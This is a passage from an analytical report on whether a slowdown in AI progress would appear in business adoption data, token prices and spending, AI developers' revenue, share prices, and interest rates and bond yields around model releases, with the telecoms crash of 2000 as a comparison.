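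Ramp's index, by contrast, gained less than a point between July and October, compared with the roughly three points expected from its pace over the past year. Ramp may have revised the July figure, and by the autumn the index was again growing by 0.7 to 1 point a month. Given what happened in 2025, a slow summer in this index is little reason to expect a lasting slowdown.

### How soon adoption reflects a change in the models

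A popular new model can show up in Ramp's data within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 9 September Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025) had reported that overall adoption rose by 1.2 points in the month of the launch, and OpenAI's share by 1.5. Half of the overall gain disappeared in September. Among consumers, ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn, which PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes to a backlash from users who disliked GPT-5 and to stronger competition. Neither reaction measured the model's ability, which was the highest yet on Epoch's index.

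Adoption figures also don't capture improvements that appeal to firms already paying for AI. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic doubled from 16.7% in December 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026. Many firms evidently thought its products had become worth buying, but most of these new customers were probably already paying another AI company, since the overall index rose by only four or five points over roughly the same months.

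A slowdown in capability would be even harder to see, because adoption could easily keep rising for several years after models stopped improving. Firms that find today's models useful would have no reason to cancel, and others would keep adopting them as they worked out what the models can do for them. New businesses would also raise the figures, because they take up AI much sooner than older ones did. In JPMorganChase's data, 10% of the small businesses founded in 2025 had paid for AI within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach 10%.

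The Census Bureau asks one forward-looking question, whether a firm expects to be using AI in six months. If firms began to lose interest, the share saying yes might fall before adoption did. Firms used to be too optimistic. In the third quarter of 2023 their answers implied that AI use would grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. By late 2025 they had become quite accurate, with over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% doing so. In the spring of 2026 at most 23% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the start of November 25% were.

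## Are customers spending less on AI?

American businesses that pay their bills through Ramp spent more on AI in October 2026 than in any earlier month. But their spending, which grew very fast until July, has barely grown since. It slowed because they paid lower prices per token, while their token use kept growing as before. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed sharply after July.

### Price times quantity

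A customer's bill depends on how many tokens it uses and what it pays for them:

spending = effective token price × tokens used

The effective token price is the average that customers pay per million tokens across the models they choose, and it can be far below the list price. According to the newspaper Star-Telegram, businesses paid 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, when the list price was $3. The gap came from caching, in which a developer charges much less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions. The choice of model affects the average even more. In Ramp figures published by the broadcaster WHIO, $1,000 bought 704 million tokens from GPT-5.5 or 14.6 billion from the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The average price can therefore fall even if no developer changes its prices.

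Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported in September that the effective price had fallen 41%, from the year's peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. At the lower price, customers must buy 69% more tokens to spend the same amount, since 1 / (1 − 0.41) = 1.69. Whether they buy that many depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity is a constant *ε*, the number of tokens used is proportional to price^(−ε).

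| Elasticity | Tokens used after a 41% price fall | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 30% | down 23% |
| 1 | up 69% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 121% | up 30% |

Nobody can read the elasticity directly from the 2026 figures, because firms would have used more tokens that year even at constant prices.

The size of the price fall also depends on the starting date. WHIO gives Ramp's average for April as 72 cents. If that figure is comparable with the index, the price fell by more than a third within weeks of its March peak, and September's price was only 6% below April's. Prices had risen again between April and September. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that between 1 August and early September OpenAI's effective price fell 38% to 48 cents and Anthropic's fell 22% to 90 cents, which implies prices of about 77 cents and $1.15 at the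 start of August. Token prices in 2026 jumped when an expensive new model came out and then fell again, so "down 41% from March" compares a high point with a low one.

### A stall after July

SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that token spending grew 42% in July and 1.5% over August and September. Kharazian reported that total AI spending on Ramp rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. That total includes subscriptions and rented chips as well as tokens.

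In September, most attention went to a 9.7% fall in August spending among the top 1% of firms, ranked by AI spending per employee. These firms account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so if they cut their spending by 10%, the total falls by 8%. All the other firms together would have to spend 40% more to make up for it.

But Ramp has repeatedly revised the numbers as late transactions came in. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) gives the October release, which implies the August figure below. The growth rate in the November release implies a new figure for September.

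| Ramp's release | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First July figure | about $7,400 | | | |
| September | $7,976 | $7,205 | | |
| October | $9,873 | about $8,570 | $9,568 | |
| November | | | about $9,400 | $10,200 |

*Monthly AI spending per employee, median of the top 1% of firms*

In Ramp's revised data, the August fall is larger, at 13%. However, the revised August figure is higher than the July figure Ramp first published. By October these firms were spending about 3% more than in July, so they had stopped increasing their budgets for a quarter rather than cut them permanently.

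July was also an unusual month to compare with. A chart in Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* (2026) shows spending per employee in the top 1% rising nearly 50% that month. A 13% fall after that rise would leave August almost 30% above June, although the figures for the rise and the fall come from different versions of the data. Large swings are common in this group. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) found that the biggest spenders' costs jumped 50% or more in about one month in four.

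Ramp suggested an innocent explanation for August, that many engineers were on holiday. Holidays can reduce AI use because people still start and supervise most of the work AI agents do, although many investors assume that agents do most of it unattended. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use follows the working week. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Agents running around the clock would push it towards a seventh, or 14.3%. Sunday use would still have grown if total weekly use rose by more than 56% between those quarters.

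Ordinary firms spend far too little to replace the heaviest users' spending. The median firm's monthly spending per employee rose quickly, from about $12 in Ramp's summer report, as cited by TechInformed, to $16.32 in October. But SaaStr calculates that it takes about 600 median firms to match one top-1% firm of the same size. Firms in the top 10% spent $813 in September and $801 in October.

### Price cuts, cheaper models and spending limits

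The effective price fell partly because developers charged less. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% on 30 July, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to SaaStr. Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Anthropic cut the price of its small Haiku model by 90% in October to match Luna. More efficient models made some of these cuts affordable, but competition clearly forced some too.

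Customers also moved to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp fell from a peak of 53% in early August to 45% in September, although it was still higher than at the start of July. In September frontier models took 67.7% of spending. If they supplied 45% of the tokens, each of their tokens cost about two and a half times as much as a token from a cheaper model. At that ratio, the shift from 53% to 45% lowered the average price by only about 7%. Even if the cheaper models had been free, the shift would have lowered it by no more than 15%.

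Over roughly the same weeks, the average customer's price fell by 22% at Anthropic and 38% at OpenAI. Most of the fall in August therefore probably came from price cuts, or from customers switching between models within each class, rather than from customers leaving frontier models. In October, frontier models' share of spending rose slightly, to 69.5%. This is weak evidence that customers are returning to expensive models, because a 90% price cut for a small model can reduce its share of spending even if customers use it more.

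Companies also limited their employees' use of AI. In the spring some had encouraged "tokenmaxxing", using as many tokens as possible, and ranked employees on leaderboards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. By the summer Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards and Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Businesses told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for all employees.

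Such a default changes which model answers without stopping anybody from using AI. It shows up in the data as a lower price, so nobody can separate it from customers' own preference for cheaper models. A cap on each employee's budget, by contrast, could reduce the number of tokens used. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that stories of blown budgets were misleading, because the top tenth of customers supply most of the revenue and were very unlikely to cut back in 2026. It estimated that even Meta, which used 70 trillion tokens a month in February, accounted for only 3–5% of Anthropic's business. The October record fits that view better than the August figures did.

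The most capable models have been surprisingly hard to sell. Tunguz cites Ramp data showing that Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of spending on Anthropic a month after its launch, although it had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a similar report in August. Kharazian told Roytburg that businesses were willing to pay high prices, but that the mid-priced models "are also really good". A developer can therefore rapidly improve its best models and earn little extra from doing so, because most customers' work doesn't need them.

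### Silicon Data's index

The company Silicon Data publishes a second measure of prices, the daily LLM Token Expenditure Index, which covers more than 400 models. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes it as the average price per million tokens, weighted by expenditure. Despite its name, the index does not measure total expenditure.

If the weights are dollars, the result will be higher than an ordinary average. Suppose customers buy 1 million tokens at $10 per million and 9 million at $1 per million. They pay $19 for 10 million tokens, or $1.90 per million. Weighted by dollars, the average is $5.74, because more than half the money went to the expensive model. A dollar-weighted index is therefore especially sensitive to changes at the top of the market, and its level is not comparable with Ramp's.

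The index's name has misled professionals. In *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, Slok (2026) wrote in June that the index tracks total spending and had roughly doubled since late 2025, as cheaper tokens led companies to buy more of them. But the index measures price, so its doubling shows that customers were paying more per token, probably because they had moved to better models. The title of Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak* mistakes a fall in price for a fall in spending, though the text explains that companies may not be using less AI. The index had fallen to $1.62 per million tokens, which puts the May peak at about $2.03, but it was still above its level in December 2025, when it began.

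In June, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) correctly read the decline as a possible sign that customers were choosing cheaper models. It argued that high prices were rationing a scarce resource, as they usually do, and that a few firms with large budgets and very hard problems would keep using frontier models while everyone else settled for "everyday" AI. It added that demand for data centres could still rise as token prices fell, as long as customers responded by using much more AI. In August, it argued that cheaper AI might increase consumption enough to justify the revenue investors expect. July's jump in spending supported that view, but since then extra use has done little more than offset lower prices.

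### Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in early November, in preparation for selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion. SaaStr puts it at $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter. SaaStr also gives a total of $33.24 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $4.72 billion for the first quarter.

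| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Added since previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.72 billion | | |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.84 billion | 145% |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% |

Growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger, but here the dollar increase also fell, by 21%. Still, a company that grew 47% every quarter would be 4.6 times as large after a year.

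That 47% overstates how fast revenue was growing by the end of the quarter. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, or roughly 15% a month. SaaStr calculates that the third-quarter total implies growth of only 3–4% a month in August and September. Most of the 47% therefore reflects growth before August. If revenue kept growing at 3.5% a month, fourth-quarter revenue would be only about 11% higher than in the third. On Ramp, spending on Anthropic's tokens rose just 0.5% in October.

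SaaStr attributes more of the slowdown to price cuts than to the summer. It cites an estimate, based on Anthropic's filing, that the cuts cost the company about $600 million in the third quarter. Anthropic fell $1.44 billion short of adding as many dollars as it had in the second quarter, so the cuts explain at most 42% of the shortfall, and probably less, because cheaper models also attract extra use. SaaStr notes that August would have had to be about two and a half times as bad as the Christmas holidays to explain the whole shortfall. But a dip the size of the Christmas one would have cost about $500 million, which together with the price cuts would account for $1.1 billion. The slowdown could therefore have happened with little weakening in demand, although nobody has shown that the summer dip was that large.

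There are far fewer figures for OpenAI. The technology analyst Evans (2026) wrote in early summer that OpenAI's annualised revenue had apparently passed $30 billion, compared with Anthropic's $47 billion. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay when they buy its models through a cloud company, while OpenAI leaves out the cloud company's share. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80.

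In September OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that revenue from business customers had grown 32% between June and July. Roytburg suspected that OpenAI had taken customers from competitors, but a growing market could also explain the increase, since token spending across Ramp's customers rose 42% in July. In October, the latest month for which Ramp has figures, spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1%. OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic by then, but both were growing far more slowly than in July.

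### When there are too few chips

Revenue measures demand only if the seller can serve everyone who wants to buy. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 units of use a month, and customers want 90 units in the first month, 130 in the second and 120 in the third. It sells 90, 100 and 100. Sales stop growing in the third month, but the sales figures don't show that demand fell by 10 units or that it still exceeded supply by 20.

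Capacity was short in the first half of 2026. In statements Tunguz collected from the companies' results, Alphabet's chief executive said in July that it was still "supply constrained". Amazon's chief executive expected to run short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027, and already saw "striking" demand for 2028. Huang had said in May that cloud companies' chips were sold out. These executives all had an interest in making demand sound strong, but the 30% rise in chip rents early in the year supported their claims.

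All of this evidence comes from before the stall in August. The best sign of a shortage in the third quarter is in Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss. That is about half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute in the quarter. Anthropic would be unlikely to buy this much if it had idle chips. But it may have needed some of the compute to train models, which would make the purchase weaker evidence of customer demand.

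The price cuts don't rule out a chip shortage, although a seller with a shortage normally raises its prices. A developer can have too few chips to run its largest model for everyone and still gain by selling more of a small one, which needs far less computing power per token. Charging more for the large model and less for the small one steers customers towards the small one. To tell weak demand from a shortage, researchers would need chip rental prices for the autumn. If customers were losing interest, rents should fall and cloud companies should have spare chips.

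### Are customers using less?

AI use on Ramp has clearly grown. Total AI spending in September was within 2% of the October record, so it cannot have been much lower than in March, when token prices peaked. If spending on tokens moved in line with the total, the number of tokens rose by at least 66% between March and September, almost exactly enough to offset the lower price. The real increase was probably much larger, because spending grew so much in July.

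October's token use can be estimated in a similar way. Kharazian reported on 11 November that the average price had fallen by 21% over the previous month. Customers' spending on tokens rose by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI in October. If both companies' prices fell in line with the average, their customers used about 27–29% more tokens than in September. This estimate is rough because the two periods don't quite match, but the price fell so much that no plausible correction would turn the increase into a decline.

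Ramp's customers increased their use by over a quarter in a month, while the world's AI computing capacity grows by about 8% a month (2.6-fold a year). They could do this only by taking capacity from others or by using tokens that need less computing power, and the latter probably explains much of the increase. Tunguz found that six models supplied 80% of the tokens in one week of August on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Those tokens cost an average of $0.50 per million, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

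New uses also favour cheap models. Engineering departments still accounted for 72% of the AI spending on Ramp that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, but their spending had fallen from its summer high even though they were using more AI. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service chatbots to rely on fast, inexpensive models. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026), an October letter, describes such models as already a threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth.

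No public source counts all the tokens the world uses, and one large customer can distort a sample. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) draws on data equivalent to about 165 trillion tokens a month. Meta's reported use in February would equal over 40% of that.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of how much work AI does, because the number used for the same job varies so much. Friar would prefer OpenAI's business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. The number of completed jobs would be a better measure of use, but only if OpenAI published it.

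## How quickly can investors react compared with users?

Investors can react to a slowdown faster than users because they trade on forecasts. If they expect slower growth over the next five years, a company's shares can halve in a day while its customers use more AI than ever. But share prices often fall because investors expect slowdowns that never happen. Investors can also be late. In the telecoms crash of 2000, they noticed the slowdown years after the engineers who ran the networks.

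### Why a share price can halve while use grows

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. In the standard formula, its price is the sum of the payouts investors expect, each reduced according to how long they have to wait:

price = Σ (expected payout in year t) / (1 + r)^t

*A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns* (Campbell, 1990) shows that any surprise in a share's return must come from a change in expected payouts or in expected future returns. For example, if the yearly return that investors require rises from 8% to 9%, a payout ten years away loses about 9% of its present value, even if forecasts of the company's profits stay the same.

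Changed forecasts can have much larger effects. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 million, and investors cut their forecast of its growth over five years from 60% a year to 40%.

| Year | Revenue at 60% growth | Revenue at 40% growth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 million | $140 million | 12.5% |
| 2 | $256 million | $196 million | 23% |
| 3 | $410 million | $274 million | 33% |
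| 4 | $655 million | $384 million | 41% |
| 5 | $1,049 million | $538 million | 49% |

If investors value the company at a fixed multiple of its year-five revenue, its valuation falls by 49% as soon as they cut their forecast. A year later, the company reports 40% revenue growth. Unless it has raised its prices, its customers are using at least 40% more AI than before.

The price can fall when investors merely think that slower growth has become more likely. Suppose they raise their estimate of the chance of the slower path from 10% to 50%. Expected year-five revenue drops from $998 million to $793 million, and the price falls by a fifth. If investors have judged the odds correctly, half of such falls will be false alarms.

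Most of a typical share's value also comes from payouts expected well over five years from now. The economist Basil Halperin estimated in a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that the stock market's payouts are 10 or 20 years away on average, weighted by their value. This month's token use therefore matters to a shareholder mainly as a clue to later years.

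### From share prices to everyday habits

The people and companies who might react to a slowdown have to wait for different things before they can act. The delays below are rough judgements based on how each group works.

| Who reacts | What has to happen first | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in listed companies | Somebody trades at a new price | Minutes to days |
| Bondholders | Somebody trades, though many company bonds rarely change hands | Days to weeks |
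| Private investors and lenders | A company raises money or needs a new loan | Months |
| Companies that build data centres | Managers revise their budgets, and builders finish work in progress | Months to over a year |
| Business customers | A contract comes up for renewal, unless they pay by the token | Days to a year |
| Individual users | People change their habits | Weeks to years |

There is good evidence that share prices react within days to news about AI models. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices had moved with the growth of AI use. Over the five days around the release of a frontier model, the most exposed companies' shares did 1.7% better than those of the least exposed. Allowing for other differences between the companies reduced that gap to 0.9%, which is weaker evidence of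 a reaction.

Users had much less reason to change their behaviour in those five days. Similarly, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that market expectations may move faster than any visible change in employment.

Private investors react more slowly because a private company's valuation changes only when someone agrees to a new deal. A developer that raised money in March may still have its March valuation in August, even if listed AI shares have fallen by a third. Private lenders may also be slow to adjust, since they treated AI firms as an ordinary risk during the boom.

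Capital spending reacts even more slowly, although it also depends on forecasts. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from this spending what the companies expect from AI. In their model, the spending makes sense if the companies expect booms that each multiply AI productivity by about 2.7. A company that stops expecting such booms can cancel future projects immediately, but it still has to decide what to do with half-finished buildings and chips it has already ordered.

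Customers can sometimes react before investors do. A firm that pays by the token can cut its use the same day, far faster than a cloud company can change its building plans. The heaviest spenders on Ramp paid 13% less in August 2026 than in July. A firm with an annual subscription may keep paying for months after its employees lose interest, so its use falls before its spending does.

The order also depends on the kind of slowdown. If models stop improving, investors will almost certainly react first, because users who are happy with the current models have no reason to do anything. If AI turns out to be less useful than customers had hoped, customers will find out before investors do, although investors might have predicted it.

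### How often share prices are right

Share prices contain information about the economy's future. *Stock Returns, Expected Returns, and Real Activity* (Fama, 1990) found that growth in production accounted for 43% of the variation in yearly returns on New York Stock Exchange shares. Adding measures of the returns investors required raised this to about 58%. *Stock Returns and Real Activity* (Schwert, 1990) extended the data back to 1889 and found that future production growth still explained much of the variation in returns.

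They are also wrong fairly often. Fama's 43% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. If returns and growth both follow a bell curve, production growth would be above average after about 27% of years with below-average returns. After a year with returns one standard deviation below average, the chance would still be about one in five.

The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, because Fama fitted the relationship to past data, which usually makes it look stronger than it will be in future. In 1966 the economist Paul Samuelson joked that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Economists who developed new leading indicators in the late 1980s found that share returns added little to forecasts that already used other economic data.

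These results concern the whole stock market and economy. AI shares are a narrower group with more uncertain profits, so they probably give more false alarms. AI shares have already gone through several scares since 2023.

Share prices may be a better guide to capital spending than to how much people use AI. In one standard theory, companies invest more when the stock market values their assets at more than it would cost to buy them. Cochrane (1991) found in *Production-Based Asset Pricing and the Link Between Stock Returns and Economic Fluctuations* that investment growth was correlated with share returns. A fall in AI shares could therefore be followed by smaller data-centre budgets even if customers did not use less AI.

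### The telecoms crash

Telecoms investors lost heavily after 2000 while internet use kept doubling. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes a boom that began in 1997 and turned to bust in 2000. Noam (2006) reports that telecoms shares lost $4 trillion worldwide, in an industry with more than $1 trillion of debt, and that network companies halved their capital investment. Spending fell later than share prices. American telecoms companies' capital spending surged in 2000, then fell sharply in 2001 and 2002.

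Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T, published the traffic figures at the University of Minnesota. They are estimates for the main long-distance links of the American internet.

| December | Traffic per month (terabytes) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | about 2-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | about 2-fold |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 2-fold |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 2-fold |
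| 2003 | 140,000–250,000 | about 1.8-fold |

There was no slowdown in use for investors to notice. Many of them had believed that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and Odlyzko considers that belief a main cause of the crash. Traffic that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while traffic that doubles every year grows fourfold. Companies that had built for 64-fold growth were in serious trouble when traffic grew only fourfold, even though few industries ever grow that fast.

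The result was a huge surplus. Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimated that the capacity of America's long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies laid five times as much fibre, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic grew only about 17-fold in those four years. If capacity matched traffic in 1997, it was about 30 times what traffic required by the end of 2001, and traffic would have had to double every year for nearly five years to fill it.

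The internet's true growth rate was publicly available before the crash. In 1998, Odlyzko and a colleague estimated that the internet was growing by about 100% a year. Yet Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* quotes Business Week reporting in October 2000 that traffic was "doubling every three months".

Some telecoms companies had even better information but did not share it. Odlyzko recalled in a message to a network engineers' mailing list that managers at the internet carrier Genuity kept quiet because people might suspect the company of losing market share. At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet service was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year.

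When telecoms shares crashed, investors were correcting a mistake about traffic that public data had contradicted for two years. The crash therefore gave no early warning of a change among users. Couper and colleagues also stress changes in technology and regulation, so the mistake was not the only cause of the crash.

AI could repeat the pattern even if neither model progress nor use slows. If cloud companies have planned for token use to grow tenfold a year and it grows threefold, their shares could crash while use is still growing quickly.

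### What interest rates imply about AI

Share prices are hard to interpret because many things affect them, so some economists look for investors' beliefs about AI in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that would either raise economic growth to over 30% a year or kill everyone. Both prospects give people less reason to save, because they expect either to be much richer or not to live to spend their savings. If people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

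The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* measures people's impatience and their risk of dying, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* reflects how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

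Chow and colleagues checked the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-protected bonds from several countries and professional forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. In an earlier version of the argument, they had concluded from low rates that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

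In March 2026 Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within the historical range. Halperin concluded that markets were not predicting 30% growth "with any strong degree of confidence".

That careful wording matters because interest rates respond surprisingly little to a moderate chance of explosive growth. The table below applies the same assumptions to a 30-year inflation-protected bond. In this example, investors expect growth of 1% a year but see some chance that it will jump to 30% after five years.

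| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 26.2% |

In the explosive future, the bond's owner is already rich, so the payout is worth almost nothing to them. A 20% chance of that future lowers the bond's price by about 20%, which adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly interest rate over 30 years. The actual rate of 2.75% fits a 20% chance almost exactly. But many other things affect interest rates, and the 2% starting point is a rough assumption, so this match is not an estimate of what investors believe. We can conclude little from the March 2026 rate except that investors were not nearly certain of an explosive future.

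It also makes interest rates a poor signal of a slowdown. If investors lowered their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from 20% to 10%, the 30-year rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Halperin noted that long-term rates had risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. A 0.4-point fall would be easy to miss among movements of that size.

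The theory has exceptions too. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that people may keep saving if growth brings new goods they badly want, because extra money stays valuable. They also accept that rates could fall if AI made the future more uncertain, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome.

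The economist Caleb Maresca has built models that give conflicting predictions about interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before the technology arrived. A second model, described by Blockworks, produced rates near zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%. In that model, people who live on wages and can't invest in risky assets save desperately because they fear AI will reduce their earnings. Maresca says the two results mark the limits of what is theoretically possible. Because that range is so wide, we can learn little from the direction of interest rates alone.

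### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how interest rates changed when new information about AI arrived. Their latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in US government bond yields, the interest rates implied by the bonds' market prices, from up to 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

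Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They usually started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release. This may be because outside testers often had access to the model before the public did, so investors could have heard about it before most users had tried it.

To see whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For the 15 days on either side of a release, changes as large as the real ones appeared about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. For the 30 days on either side, they appeared 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

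They then separated good news from bad using forecasts of when a certain kind of general AI will arrive, taken from the forecasting website Metaculus. The typical forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was clear only for the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. It did not depend on any single release, though dropping certain combinations of two or three could make it statistically insignificant.

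The 13 disappointing releases are the closest thing in this study to news of a slowdown, and government bond yields did not rise significantly around them. One possible reason is that these releases were not very disappointing. Forecasters on another Metaculus question became slightly more confident around these releases too that human-level AI would exist before 2040.

Lenders to companies did seem to notice the disappointing releases. The extra interest companies pay compared with the government rose significantly around those releases. Such a rise could be a useful early warning of a slowdown, but Andrews and Farboodi examined many financial series, and a few were likely to show a pattern by chance. The S&P 500 share index and Nvidia's shares showed little pattern around either group of releases.

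Borri and colleagues did find a reaction in share prices because they compared exposed companies with unexposed ones, which removes market-wide movements. An investor response to AI news would probably be hard to detect in a broad share index.

It is still unclear why good news about AI would lower bond yields, when Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite. In a simple economic model, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. That would be a strange response to faster progress, and Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's assumptions.

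Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more cheerful explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue a lot but government spending only a little, so government debt becomes safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth should lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully price it in. At that ratio, a 0.1-point fall in yields per release would imply only 0.014 points of extra growth, or about 0.4 points over 30 releases, which is far more believable. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

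A more basic problem, raised by Björkegren (2025) in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, is that nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that only their developers can run or modify them freely. Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so there was roughly no effect across all 47.

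Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. If that is right, the bond market was not responding to the pace of progress. It may have been responding to who would profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi reply that their results are similar when they include models from Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models. Björkegren's list includes more developers and many smaller releases, so the disagreement is partly about which releases gave investors new information.

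Together these studies suggest that investors may react to new models within days or weeks, but nobody can yet tell from bond yields whether investors think AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### When investors learn from users

Investors also watch users. Some buy data on card payments, app use or website visits, and several companies now collect similar data on AI. Borri and colleagues analysed OpenRouter data covering 380 trillion tokens, which recorded each customer's daily use of each model. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, mostly for developers and other sophisticated users, but these may be the customers most likely to switch or cut back quickly.

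An investor with access to such data would still react after users, but could sell AI shares within days of customers cutting back, weeks before any public figures appeared.

Borri and colleagues' results don't establish how often this happens. They show that some companies' shares rise and fall with AI use from week to week and that those shares later earned higher returns, but not whether share prices or AI use moved first within the week. To find out, researchers would need the daily figures and the exact time each investor received them.

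Investors may not know what users are doing even when excellent data exists, because companies can withhold it, as the telecoms companies did. When OpenAI missed its user target for 2025, anyone with the internal figures could have known months before investors who relied on published ones. Outside data can also mislead, as Ramp's first figures for July and August did before late transactions came in.

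### When a funding retreat slows progress

The telecoms crash also shows how a loss of funding can hold back a technology. Noam reports that research and development in the industry "withered" afterwards. Companies struggling to survive had little money to improve the technology, even though it had not reached a limit.

AI developers face the same danger because they need ever more compute. In the earlier example, where compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year. If less funding cut compute growth to 1.5-fold a year, the index would rise by about 8.5 points a year, or less if efficiency gains also slowed.

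The effect would take time to appear, because developers would still receive chips they had already ordered and builders would finish data centres that were nearly complete. Once progress had slowed, the index would probably not show it for another seven months or more. By then, the fall in share prices might be a year or two old, and investors would appear to have foreseen the slowdown well in advance.

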